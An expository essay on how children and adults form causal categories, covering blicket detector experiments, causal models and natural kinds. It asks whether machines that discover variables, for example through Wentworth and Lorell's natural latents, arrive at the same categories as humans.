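# How people learn causal categories, and whether machines that discover variables find the same ones

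## Causal categories and what it means to share them

A causal category is a group of things that belong together because of what they cause, what causes them, or the part they play in a causal process. Poisons belong together because of what they do to a body, and cases of tuberculosis because the same bacterium causes them all. Triggers, such as a key in an ignition or a match at a fuse, look different and set off different things, but they belong together because each starts a process that then runs by itself. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such groups for decades, often calling them "kinds". Computer scientists study the related problem of how a program can learn from raw data which features of the world are worth tracking. Both lines of work bear on whether a machine that learns from evidence like people's ends up with categories like people's.

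Developmental psychologists built a box called the blicket detector to study how children learn about causes. It lights up and plays music when certain blocks touch it, and does nothing when others do. Suppose some of the blocks are red and some are blue. Sorting them by colour takes only a glance, but sorting them by whether they start the machine requires testing each one. The blocks that start it form a causal category.

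An object's appearance is often a poor guide to what it can cause. Gopnik and Nazzi (2003), in *Words, kinds and causal powers*, point out that a stereo's remote control may look like the television's but does not turn it on, and that vodka looks like water but kills plants. On their account, when we put objects into one kind, we are often claiming that they have the same causal powers, now and in future. The category is useful because that claim also covers objects nobody has tested yet.

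Sorting objects by their effects can give different groups than sorting them by the causes inside them. Suppose that each active block holds a magnet, which closes a switch inside the box and starts the music. A block with no magnet could also start the music if it were heavy enough to press the switch down. It would belong with the active blocks if we sorted by effect, but not if we sorted by internal cause. The first grouping is useful to someone who wants music, and the second to someone who wants to know which blocks will stick to a refrigerator.

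### Variables, interventions and hidden causes

A variable is anything that can take different values, as colour can be red or blue. It is causal if changing its value from outside would change something else. Repainting a block doesn't affect the box, but taking out the magnet stops the music, so for this machine the presence of the magnet is a causal variable and colour is not.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation records the value it takes by itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* gives an example in which a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but a person who has just switched them on does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* counts any suitably independent outside process as an intervention, whether or not a human is involved, so a flood that stripped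 the paint off the blocks would count, just as painting them would.

Observing and intervening can give different probabilities. Suppose two workshops make the blocks. One paints its 100 blocks red and puts magnets in 90 of them; the other paints its 100 blocks blue and puts magnets in 10. A red block picked at random starts the machine with probability 0.9. If all 200 blocks are then painted red, the probability for a block picked at random is 0.5, because painting doesn't change which blocks have magnets. In the usual notation, P(start | red) = 0.9 but P(start | do(red)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention.

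A causal model represents such facts as arrows and conditional probabilities. Here, arrows run from workshop to colour, from workshop to magnet, and from magnet to music. Each variable has a probability for each of its values given its direct causes. For example, a block has a 0.9 probability of holding a magnet if it comes from the first workshop and 0.1 if it comes from the second. The causal Markov assumption links the arrows to the probabilities. Under this assumption, once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else helps to predict it except its own effects. A child who knows that a block holds a magnet therefore learns nothing more about the music from hearing which workshop made the block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains how to use a model of this form to work out which variables are associated, what an intervention would do and what would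 have happened otherwise.

One can also reason backwards, from probabilities to arrows. Gopnik and Nazzi take a person who notices that wine and sleepless nights go together, and that both go with parties. Perhaps parties lead the person to drink and, separately, cause sleeplessness through excitement. Or perhaps parties lead to wine and wine causes the sleeplessness. If excitement is the cause, the person will lie awake after a party even without drinking, and wine will make no difference on party nights. If wine is the cause, the person will sleep well after a party without it. The right cure also depends on which structure is correct. *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004) proposes that children build a "causal map" of the world by similar computations, and describes the map with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of arrows with probabilities attached.

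To a child who cannot open the block, the magnet is a hidden cause, an unobserved variable that the child infers because it explains what the child does observe. Statisticians call it a latent variable. Gopnik and Nazzi use this idea to explain what a kind is. When we call an animal a tiger, we suppose that one underlying variable causes its stripes, growl and hunting, and causes the same features in other tigers. We can then make predictions. For example, if several cats turn out to be immune to a disease, the immunity probably comes from whatever makes them cats, so the next cat should be immune too.

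Whether a variable is hidden, or latent, depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which was latent for most astronomers but observable for Johann Galle once he had his telescope. According to the paper, this means that developers cannot give an AI system direct feedback on its answers about variables that are hidden from the developers.

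So far the learner has started with variables already labelled "colour" and "magnet". A camera, however, produces only millions of brightness values. None of these is the colour of a block, and the same values would support many other descriptions, such as the total amount of red in the scene or the distance from the left-hand block to the table's edge. Variable discovery is the task of learning from raw data which variables to describe the world with, before or while learning how they are related. These variables form part of the learner's world model, the internal model it uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. People appear to use something similar when they imagine a trip by bicycle and a trip by bus to decide which would be quicker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this mental simulation.

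### Three ways for two learners to agree

Two learners, whether people or programs, can share a category in at least three senses. They may sort things into the same groups. They may judge the same things to be similar. Or it may be possible to compute one learner's variable from the other's. Learners can share a category in one sense but not another, even with just eight blocks on a table, four red and four blue, where half of each colour starts the machine.

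| | Active | Inert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

One learner sorts the eight blocks by colour and the other by power. We can measure how far their groups agree with mutual information, which is how much one sorting reveals about the other. For each cell of the table, we multiply the share of blocks in it by the base-2 logarithm of (cell count × 8) / (row total × column total), then add up the four results. Each cell holds two blocks, so it gives (2/8) × log₂(16/16) = 0.25 × 0 = 0. The sortings share 0 bits, so knowing that a block is red doesn't help predict whether it works.

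The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of blocks instead. Eight blocks make 28 pairs. Four pairs fall together in both sortings, 8 share a colour only, 8 share a power only, and 8 share neither. The learners agree about the 4 pairs that both put together and the 8 that both keep apart, which gives a plain Rand index of 12/28, or 0.43. That looks like partial agreement, but much of it comes free. Each sorting puts 12 of the 28 pairs together, so if the two were unrelated one would expect agreement on (12/28)² + (16/28)² = 25/49 of the pairs, or 0.51. The adjusted index subtracts this baseline and rescales the result so that identical sortings score 1:

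(21/49 − 25/49) / (1 − 25/49) = −4/24 = −1/6 ≈ −0.17

A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce on average (Gates and Ahn, 2017, *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*). The index can be negative even when the mutual information is exactly zero, because a random choice of active blocks often splits unevenly between the colours, and an uneven split gives more agreement than an even one. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight blocks are active. In 36 of them the active blocks split evenly, as in the fully crossed table, and the index is −1/6. In 32 they split three to one and the index is 1/8, and in the other two they are all one colour and the index is 1. The average over all 70 is zero. An even split gives the lowest index possible for these two sortings, but *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo,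 2020) shows that the lowest possible value for any two sortings is −1/2.

The score depends on the baseline. The usual baseline shuffles blocks among groups of fixed size. Gates and Ahn also derive one that fixes only the number of groups. Under that baseline, with two groups in each sorting, the eight blocks score about −0.14, which is close to their score under the usual one. In Gates and Ahn's larger examples, the choice of baseline changes which sortings count as most alike.

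Two learners can group things the same way and still disagree about how similar they are. Both may separate active blocks from inert ones, but when shown two red active blocks and a blue active one, one learner picks the blue block as the odd one out while the other sees all three as alike. Researchers measure agreement about similarity with an odd-one-out task. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compares the image that people pick out of three with the image that a neural network's internal representation puts farthest from the other two. On the eight blocks, a learner who attends only to colour and one who attends only to power both have a definite answer for 40 of the 56 possible triples. They give the same answer for 8 of those 40, fewer than the third expected from guessing. This kind of agreement is called representational alignment, and *Getting aligned on representational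 alignment* (2023) divides the work on it into measuring it, bridging between different representations and increasing it.

In the remaining sense, two learners share a category if one learner's variable can be computed from the other's. Suppose another learner attends to both features and sorts the blocks into four piles of two. Compared with the piles of the learner who sorts by power alone, these score an adjusted Rand index of only 4/11, or 0.36. But a block's pile determines whether it works, so the mutual information between pile and power is 1 bit, which is all the information there is about power. Power does not determine the pile, so the computation works in only one direction, whereas agreement over groups is always symmetric.

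Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study this relation in general. They ask when one of two agents can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of the other's, if the two make identical predictions about everything they both observe but may use entirely different hidden variables. Identical predictions are not enough to guarantee this. A learner who has memorised the eight blocks by the scratches on their sides predicts the music as well as one who knows about magnets. The magnet variable can be worked out from the memorised list, but the scratches can't be worked out from the magnet variable.

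### Five views of where the categories come from

On one view, two learners come to share a causal category because the same causes in the world shape what they learn. Blocks with magnets differ from blocks without them in recurring ways, so any learner that predicts well will end up tracking the difference, and a machine given similar data should find the human category whatever its design.

A rival view emphasizes the learner's prior knowledge. In *Psychological Review*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum observe that people infer causes from samples too small for any statistical test to yield a significant result, which suggests that something besides the data narrows the options. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls general expectations that do this overhypotheses. For example, someone who assumes that beliefs and desires cause human actions will consider only explanations that include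 them. On this view, a machine with the same data but different expectations should form different categories.

The third view is that infants are born prepared for certain categories, above all agents, which are things that act for goals. It predicts that a machine without that preparation will match people's categories well for things like magnets but poorly for minds.

Or people may learn the categories from the words other people use. A child who hears two dissimilar blocks called by the same name has a reason to look for what they share. If people learn categories mainly this way, a machine trained on human text should acquire human categories, and one trained only on video should miss many of them.

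On the last view, categories depend on culture and purpose, so a cook and a botanist may sort the same plants differently and both be right. A machine's categories should then agree with those of the people whose records and tasks shaped its training, and there may be no single human set for them to match.

More than one of these views can be partly true, and some evidence fits all of them. We would expect a language model to sort things as its users do whether the categories are fixed by the world, by words or by culture. Learners that lack one of these influences, such as infants who do not yet talk or machines that have never seen a sentence, are more informative.

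### Values stated in categories

The answer matters because people state their values in terms of their categories. A rule against poisoning depends on what counts as a poison, and a promise to keep children safe depends on what counts as a child and what counts as harm. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems must share people's concepts before anyone can try to give them people's values. Their example is a young child and an adult dividing juice between a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child, who has no concept of volume, believes the tall glass holds more even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may care equally about fairness and still disagree about what a fair share is. Rane and colleagues also cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background.

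The same problem arises with the eight blocks. Suppose a machine is told to clear away every block that could wake the baby, but it has come to use "blocks that make noise" for the red ones. It removes four blocks, two of them harmless, and leaves two noisy ones on the table. The learner with four piles could follow the instruction perfectly, despite its score of 0.36, because a block's power can be computed from its pile. So for an instruction to keep its meaning, the human variable must be computable from the machine's variables. This is only a minimum requirement. Rane and colleagues warn that similar internal representations do not guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do, and a machine able to compute a human variable might still act on another one. A match may also be temporary, because a learner may revise its world model until it no longer contains the variables in which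 its goal was stated. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis.

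## How children and adults sort things by what they cause

The blocks in the blicket detector experiments are ordinary pieces of wood, and a hidden assistant decides which ones set off the detector. *Detecting blickets* (Gopnik and Sobel, 2000) used a wooden box with a red plastic top and a wire that ran to a switch the children could not see. Any block started the box when the switch was on, and none did when it was off. The children never suspected the assistant, and the power seemed to lie in the block. This setup lets an experimenter give the same power to blocks that look nothing alike, or to only one of two identical blocks.

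### Causal power against colour and shape

Gopnik and Sobel tested children aged two, three and four. In the first task, the experimenter set out four blocks and placed each on the box in turn, twice. Two of the blocks started the box. The experimenter called one of these a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket. Nobody had told the children that blickets had anything to do with the box. In some sets the four blocks all looked the same or all looked different, so appearance gave no clue, but even the two-year-olds tended to hand over the other block that had started the box.

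The other, harder sets each held two pairs of lookalikes, with one working block per pair. The child had to choose between a block that looked like the blicket but did nothing, a block that looked different but worked, and a block that matched in neither way. According to Gopnik and Nazzi, two-year-olds chose the lookalike most often, but they chose the working block more often than the one that matched in neither way. Three- and four-year-olds were equally likely to choose the lookalike or the working block.

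A child could pass the easier version without any idea of causation, just by grouping the two blocks that were present when the exciting lights and music came on. To test this, the experimenter held each block above the box without letting it touch. With two of the blocks, he also pressed the top of the box with his hand, and it came on. These blocks were paired with the music as regularly as before, but the hand was plainly the cause. Children of all ages then chose at random when the blocks' appearance gave no clue, and chose by appearance when it did.

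Another task tested the reverse inference, from a block's name to its causal power. The experimenter said that two of the four blocks were blickets, showed that one of them started the box, and asked for another that would make it go. The first blicket might be a green square and the second a red cylinder, while the other two blocks were a green square and a red cylinder that were not blickets. Three- and four-year-olds chose the second blicket even though the other green square looked more like the first. Two-year-olds did so less reliably.

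Many of the children who went by looks also misremembered what they had seen. After saying that both green squares were blickets, they wrongly said that both had started the box. Nazzi and Gopnik (2000), in *A shift in children’s use of perceptual and causal cues to categorization*, followed this up with children of three and a half and four and a half. They first checked that the children could report which block had worked when that was their only task, and all the children did well. In the main task, about 20% of the time, children of both ages chose the lookalike while correctly recalling that it had done nothing. The younger children chose the lookalike and also claimed that it had worked 46% of the time, compared with 12% for the older children.

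Counting both kinds of answer, children went by looks about two-thirds of the time at three and a half and about a third of the time at four and a half. Almost all of the difference between the ages comes from false memories, so the younger children were not simply less interested in causes. They seem to have expected blocks that look alike to act alike, which is usually true, and to have remembered the demonstration to match.

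Small changes in the task also affect whether children sort by causal power or by looks. Nazzi and Gopnik found that four-and-a-half-year-olds sorted by power more often when the experimenter said that a block "makes the machine work" than when he said only that the machine worked. The wording made no difference at three and a half. *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000) reports similar results for function, meaning what an object is for. Four-year-olds more often extended a new name to objects with the same function when that function explained how the object was built, and when they took longer to answer. A child who chooses by looks may therefore sometimes be giving a quick first answer when they could have chosen by function.

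### Sorting without a new word

In these tasks the experimenter taught the children a new word, and hearing a word might lead a child to look past colour and shape. Nazzi and Gopnik (2003), in *Sorting and acting with objects in early childhood*, left the word out. Sixteen children aged 30 months saw three blocks of different colours and shapes go on the box, and two of the blocks started it. The experimenter held up one of those two and asked for "the one that goes with the one I have". The children handed over the other working block 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the experimenter then asked them to start the box with one of the two blocks they had just chosen between, they picked the working block 79% of the time.

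Nazzi and Gopnik think the same causal knowledge guided both answers, but the data support this only weakly. Children got both questions right or both wrong in 71 of the 96 trials. Given how often they were right on each question, this would have happened in about 64 trials even if the two answers had been unrelated.

The control experiment gives firmer evidence that these children were thinking about causes. Sixteen other children of the same age watched the experimenter hold blocks above the machine and press it with a finger. They sorted the blocks at chance (53%). At the end, the experimenter took all the blocks away and asked the children to make the machine go. Two refused to try, and the other 14 all pressed it with a finger. The experimenter had always held a block in his other hand when he pressed it, so they were not just copying him.

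Even so, 30-month-olds had not divided the blocks into those that work and those that don't. In a third experiment, only one of three blocks started the machine, and the experimenter held up one of the two that had failed. The 30-month-olds matched it with the other failed block only 53% of the time, although they used the right block in 87% of their attempts to start the machine. At 36 months, children matched the failed blocks 69% of the time. The younger children seem to have had a category closer to "things that do something interesting" than to "things that work, as opposed to things that don't." Gopnik and Nazzi used a similar three-block task and found no causal sorting at 24 months.

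### What children think is inside

Children can sort blocks by what they do without supposing that something inside the blocks is responsible. *The Blicket Within* (Sobel, Yoachim and colleagues, 2007) tested whether children also make this inference, using blocks that opened. Sixty-four four-year-olds saw that a hollow white block did nothing when empty, started the machine with one metal part inside, and did nothing with a different metal part inside. The experimenter then put the two parts into two identical blue blocks, one in each, closed them, and asked the child to make the machine light up.

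The children chose the block with the effective part 61% of the time. This result is weak because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the children strongly preferred the block on the right. Their answers about the parts themselves were much clearer. When the experimenter took the parts out and asked about each one, 83% of the children said that the effective part was a blicket and the other was not, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. However, the children may have seen the parts as separate objects in a container, though none of them tried to take a part out and put it on the machine.

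In later experiments, Sobel and colleagues gave the blocks no names and did not show children that insides and effects went together. Four-year-olds still expected a block's inside to indicate what it would do, and they preferred a block that shared a part inside over one that shared an outward feature. In another experiment, four-year-olds inferred that blocks with the same effect had the same insides, whereas three-year-olds relied more on outward appearance.

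The three-year-olds' difficulty may be specific to machines. In *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children Are Bayesian*, Sobel and Munro (2006) showed half of 32 three-year-olds an ordinary blicket machine. For the other half, they put a cardboard face on the box, called it Mr. Blicket and had it light up when someone talked to it. Each child saw two blocks start the box and a third fail. One of the working blocks, which looked just like the failed one, turned out to be "made of red stuff" inside, and the experimenter asked for another block made of red stuff. Children who thought that Mr. Blicket liked the blocks chose the other working block 70% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw a machine.

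Sobel and Munro point out a flaw in this comparison. The experimenter told one group that Mr. Blicket "likes this one", which connects the effect with the block, but told the other only that the machine was going. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the wording.

### Backward blocking

Children can also change their minds about a block without seeing it again. Psychologists test this with a procedure called backward blocking. They put two blocks, A and B, on the box together and it starts. Then they put A on alone and it starts again. The first event shows that at least one of the blocks works. The second shows that A works, which is enough to explain the first, so there is no longer any special reason to suspect B. B may still work, and the sensible guess about it is the same as for any untested block, which depends on how common blickets are.

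Simple association predicts instead that a learner will treat B exactly like a block that has been on the box once, with a partner, and about which the learner has no other evidence. Suppose the learner keeps a score for each block, which rises when the block and the music occur together and falls when the block appears without music. B's score rises when A and B start the box together, but it doesn't change when A goes on alone, because B is absent.

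Sobel and Munro describe an earlier experiment by Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik that varied how common blickets were. Children first saw 12 identical blocks go on the machine one at a time. For some children 2 of the 12 worked, and for others 10 did. The children then took the test with A and B. Four-year-olds tended to call B a blicket when blickets were common, but not when they were rare. Three-year-olds generally called B a blicket in both cases, including 13 of the 16 who had learned that blickets were rare.

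The four-year-olds' answers are hard to explain by saying that they had seen most of the blocks fail and so associated the blocks' shared look with silence. Sobel and Munro's experiment also included two blocks, X and Y, that looked just like B and were placed on the box only together. Each had started the box once with a partner, as B had. Twenty-five three-year-olds took part, after learning that Mr. Blicket liked only 2 blocks in 12. They said that he liked X and Y 80% of the time, but only 44% said that he liked B. The relevant difference is that they had seen him respond to B's partner, A, alone.

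These three-year-olds did much better than the ones who had seen a machine. Sobel and Munro suggest that a child must believe that blickets reliably start the box before A's success can lead the child to doubt that B is one. If blickets sometimes fail, A may have failed when the two were together, and B may have started the box. On this account, three-year-olds already reason in line with Bayes' rule but lack a firm belief about machines. However, the two groups came from different experiments with different wording, so the comparison is only suggestive. Younger children may have the basic ability too. Sobel and Kirkham (2006), in *Blickets and babies*, found that 24-month-olds drew inferences like those of preschoolers, but that 19-month-olds could not yet reason backwards in this way.

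### Watching and acting

People can't always tell by watching whether something is a cause or merely goes along with one, as with the red blocks and their magnets. If a toy always lights up just after a block moves, a child can push the block to find out whether it makes the toy light up.

Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, found that toddlers often don't take this step. In their first experiment, a block slid along a track by itself until it touched a second block, which was connected to a toy plane by a bright orange wire. The plane then lit up and spun. A hidden assistant controlled both the block and the plane, but adults who saw the display believed that the block set off the plane. The experimenters showed this four times to 18 toddlers (average age 24 months) and 18 preschoolers (average age 47 months). They then had the block touch the second block without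 starting the plane. Sixteen children in each group looked towards the plane anyway, so they had learned to expect it to start.

The experimenter then pushed the block towards the child and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Ten of the 16 preschoolers moved the block to the base within a minute, but none of the 16 toddlers did. After the experimenter had slid the block almost all the way, 14 toddlers completed the movement, but none of them looked up to see whether the plane would start. Of the 16 preschoolers, 14 did. The toddlers did want the plane to spin, since all of them started it again and again when the experimenters later showed them how.

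Bonawitz and colleagues then looked for conditions that would help toddlers. They counted a child as successful if the child moved the block to its target and then looked to the toy for the result.

| What the toddlers saw or heard | Successful toddlers |
|---|---|
| The block moved by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The block moved by itself, and the plane never failed to start | 1 of 14 |
| The experimenter seemed to push the block | 13 of 16 |
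| The block moved by itself, then the experimenter seemed to push it once | 9 of 16 |
| The block and the toy were in direct contact | 11 of 16 |
| The experimenter described the events in causal words (two versions) | 8 of 16 and 10 of 16 |
| The experimenter described them in non-causal words | 1 of 16 |

The comparisons need some caution because each experiment recruited its own children instead of randomly assigning them to conditions, but the differences are large. Direct contact, an adult's action, or a phrase such as "make it go" helped many toddlers treat an event they could predict as one they could bring about themselves.

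In blicket detector experiments, an adult usually puts the block on the box, so that the two touch, and often says that blickets make it go. Two- and three-year-olds who succeed at the task may therefore be relying on the adult's action, the visible contact and the causal language, all of which are missing when a child sees the wind shake fruit from a tree.

Older children can learn that one object makes another work without touching it, at least when an adult is acting. Kushnir and Gopnik (2007), in *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning*, showed 41 three- and four-year-olds a toy that started when the experimenter held an object several inches above it, but not when she put a different object on it. Another 20 children saw the opposite. The experimenter then handed each child a new kind of object, a rock crystal, and asked the child to make the toy go. All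 20 who had seen contact work put the crystal on the toy. Of those who had seen contact fail, 79% of the older children, who averaged just under four, held it above the toy. So did 71% of the younger ones, who averaged just over three, but there were only 17 of them, so that result could be chance.

In another of Kushnir and Gopnik's experiments, a toy was running with two objects present, only one of which could start it alone. The experimenter asked 30 four-year-olds to stop the toy. The right answer was to remove only the object that could start it, which the children had never done or seen anyone do. They were able to work out which object that was. They couldn't have been copying someone or repeating something that had worked before, so their success is stronger evidence of causal understanding than naming or sorting. Throughout the experiments, though, children did better when the cause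 touched the toy.

### Causes and effects in adult categories

Adults use what they know about causes when they sort things. Gopnik and Nazzi cite experiments by the psychologists Woo-kyoung Ahn and Bob Rehder, in which adults gave more weight to shared causes than to shared effects. For example, shared DNA counts for more than shared colour in deciding what kind of animal something is, because DNA is more likely to cause the animal's other features. Gopnik and Nazzi also report that Rehder showed that adults' classifications match the predictions of a Bayes net, a model that uses arrows to link causes to their effects.

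The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment appeals to the same tendency. He imagined a planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. His intuition was that the liquid is not water. Gopnik and Nazzi explain this intuition causally. The different composition would eventually produce different effects, such as a different reaction with some other chemical, and scientists would use those effects to tell the two liquids apart.

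A block counts as a blicket because of its effect, but adults seem to care most about what lies behind the effects. Four-year-olds resemble adults here, since they infer that blocks with the same effect have the same insides. Three-year-olds make this inference when Mr. Blicket likes the blocks, but not when the blocks activate a machine, so they may group the blocks that work without thinking about what makes them work. Both age groups could then form the same group of blocks with different ideas of what its members have in common, and the difference would matter if someone swapped the insides of two blocks.

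Some psychologists think that children begin to rely on deeper properties much later. Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) taught 208 four- and five-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults new categories in which what belonged together conflicted with what looked alike. They concluded that young children generalise almost entirely by similarity, that seven-year-olds are in transition, and that only adults could use category membership without help directing their attention. This is hard to reconcile with three-year-olds choosing a blicket over its lookalike. However, those children had just watched a striking event, which may have given them some of the help with attention that Sloutsky and colleagues found necessary.

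### What the experimenter supplies

In all the blicket experiments, the child starts with a few separate objects on a table and learns only which of them has a power that the machine makes obvious. The child doesn't have to work out where one block ends and the next begins, or that a block is the sort of thing that could have a power. These results are therefore much stronger evidence about how children choose among variables than about how they discover them.

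The child also does not have to decide how broad the category should be, because in the standard task the experimenter has usually picked out a few blocks, shown that each works or fails, and provided the word "blicket". Suppose instead that a table holds 10 steel objects, 10 brass ones, 20 stones and 20 sponges, and that only the metal objects start a machine. Each possible category can be scored by taking the share of objects inside it that work and subtracting the share of objects outside it that work. "Steel" scores 10/10 − 10/50 = 0.8, "hard things" scores 20/40 − 0/20 = 0.5, and "metal" scores 1, the highest possible. Someone who met these objects without an experimenter would have to find the category "metal" before choosing it.

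The children also came from similar backgrounds. Nazzi and Gopnik's 30-month-olds came mostly from white, middle-class families, as did Kushnir and Gopnik's preschoolers, and 51 of the 64 children in Sobel and colleagues' first experiment were white. We cannot tell from these experiments whether children who grow up with different tools, words and teaching would begin to favour causes over appearance at the same age.

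## The view that causes in the world fix the categories

Someone who met the 60 objects without an experimenter would need a reason to try "metal" before the countless other ways of sorting them. On the view that the world supplies our categories, the reason lies in the objects. Metal things tend to shine, ring when struck, feel cold and conduct electricity because of how their atoms bind together. Learners who notice a few of these features will find that the rest come with them, even if their senses or their plans for the metal differ from ours.

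Philosophers call groups like this natural kinds. A natural kind exists whether or not anybody has named it, as gold did before there were people. If the world is divided into natural kinds, all learners have the same ones to find.

### Properties that a mechanism keeps together

On the traditional account, each natural kind has an essence, a set of internal properties that every member has and nothing else has. For gold, the essence is having 79 protons. Many philosophers of biology think that species have no such essence. A cat, for example, can lack a tail, a leg or the ability to purr and still be a cat.

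The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a different account, in which a kind is a homeostatic property cluster. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* reduces Boyd's account to two main conditions. A family of properties must occur together in an important number of cases, and something must usually keep them together. Some of the properties may favour the presence of others, an underlying mechanism may maintain them all, or both. No single property is necessary for membership, so a cat without a tail can still belong to the kind.

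Domestic cats show how the account works. They share whiskers, retractable claws, slit pupils and thousands of less obvious features of anatomy and chemistry. Cats mate with cats, so their genes spread through the population but rarely leave it. Kittens inherit those genes and grow inside cats, and a kitten that differs too much from other cats is less likely to survive and breed. These processes keep the features together, so someone who has checked a few features of a new cat can predict many others.

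A small calculation shows how much a cluster of traits helps prediction. Suppose that half the animals on an island belong to one species, that each of three traits occurs in 90% of its members and 10% of the other animals, and that the traits are independent within each group. An animal picked at random has the third trait with probability 0.5. If it has the first trait, it belongs to the species with probability 0.9, so it has the third trait with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it has the first two, that rises to 0.89. A learner who had never heard of the species and only kept track of which traits go together could make the same predictions by supposing a hidden variable with two values, which would represent whether an animal belongs to the species.

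In a comment on Boyd, Hacking (1991) says that Boyd's account explains Bertrand Russell's older idea that natural kinds are like neighbourhoods in topology, where points lie close together. He adds that it is compatible with John Stuart Mill's belief in "real Kinds", whose almost inexhaustible properties do not follow from one another. On Boyd's account, a mechanism connects them instead.

Diseases may fit the account too. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that a disease's pathophysiology (what goes wrong in the body) is a mechanism that explains why the disease's symptoms, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together.

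### Species whose members look different

Accounts based on shared properties have trouble with species that come in several forms. A queen ant differs greatly from a worker, and a female triplewart seadevil, a deep-sea fish, has so little in common with the male that their shared properties probably would not distinguish the species from its relatives. The philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen pressed this objection, pointing out that a species maintains certain differences among its members as reliably as it maintains similarities.

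Boyd answered by putting conditional properties in the cluster, such as "if male and in the first molt, P". Every member, male or female, then has nearly the same properties. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* objects that it is often unclear what it would take for a particular female to have been male. It also rejects the philosopher P. D. Magnus's proposal to find the mechanism behind a cluster and count whatever it produces as a member. Sexual reproduction among cats produces both males and females, as he wants, but also the mutants that found new species.

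The paper's own solution is to redefine "occurring together" so that two properties occur together if the presence of one carries information about the presence of the other. A worker ant looks little like a queen, but a worker on the path is good evidence that a queen is nearby, and of what she is like. The cluster for the species then contains all its forms and the informational links between them.

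### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell also define categories by information, and they add a theorem about when two learners must share a category. The learners, Alice and Bob, predict the same data but may use different hidden variables. They agree on where to divide the data into two parts, X and Y. For example, X might be how an animal looks and Y how it sounds.

A hidden variable H mediates between the parts if X and Y are independent once we know H:

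P(X, Y | H) = P(X | H) × P(Y | H)

On the island, the species mediates between the traits. A hidden variable is redundant if we can work it out from X alone and from Y alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which we can work out from any small patch of the bicycle. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant and mediates. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of a distant one.

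Their central theorem is that if Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's variable mediates, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. Because Bob's variable mediates, X and Y are independent given its value, so what Alice computes from X is independent of what she computes from Y. But her two results always match, because her variable is redundant. If Bob's value left her result uncertain, say "cat" with probability q and "dog" otherwise, two independent results would differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Since they never differ, q must be 0 or 1, which means Bob's value determines Alice's.

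Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediating variable Bob might use. Bob could memorise X, which is itself a mediator because once we know X, learning it again tells us nothing more about Y. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X alone and, by the same argument, a function of Y alone.

If both learners' variables are natural latents, each learner's variables are a function of the other's, and the learners differ only in their labels. Otherwise, one learner's variables may be a function of the other's but not the reverse, as with the memorised scratches and the magnets.

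The theorem does not show that Bob will use a mediating variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many systems will track natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with little room for information has a reason to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

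Supporters of this view also point to evidence that learners converge, such as similarities between neural networks and the speed at which babies learn words. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to divide 20 animals into dogs and non-dogs. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining divisions, so three examples leave 131,072. A child who then sorts the other 17 animals correctly must have been considering only a few divisions before hearing the word. The child's own expectations, rather than clusters in the world, might have narrowed the options.

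### A coin with two possible biases

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem needs a version that tolerates error. Suppose a factory makes two types of coin in equal numbers. One type lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with 0.7. We pick a coin and flip it 200 times, and let X be the first 100 flips and Y the last 100. Once we know the type, the two halves are independent, so the type mediates exactly. The type is redundant to the extent that each half reveals it on its own.

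The best guess from one half is that the coin is a 0.7 coin if more than 50 flips landed heads and a 0.3 coin if fewer did. If exactly 50 did, we guess at random. A 0.3 coin gives 30 heads in 100 flips on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6, so a wrong guess requires a result more than four standard deviations from the average. The exact probabilities for a 0.3 coin are:

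- more than 50 heads: Σ C(100, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 51 to 100 ≈ 0.0000090
- exactly 50 heads: C(100, 50) × 0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000130

The chance of a wrong guess is 0.0000090 + ½ × 0.0000130 ≈ 0.0000155, or about 1 in 64,000. The chance is the same for a 0.7 coin, by symmetry. The chance that at least one of the two halves gives a wrong guess is about 1 in 32,000.

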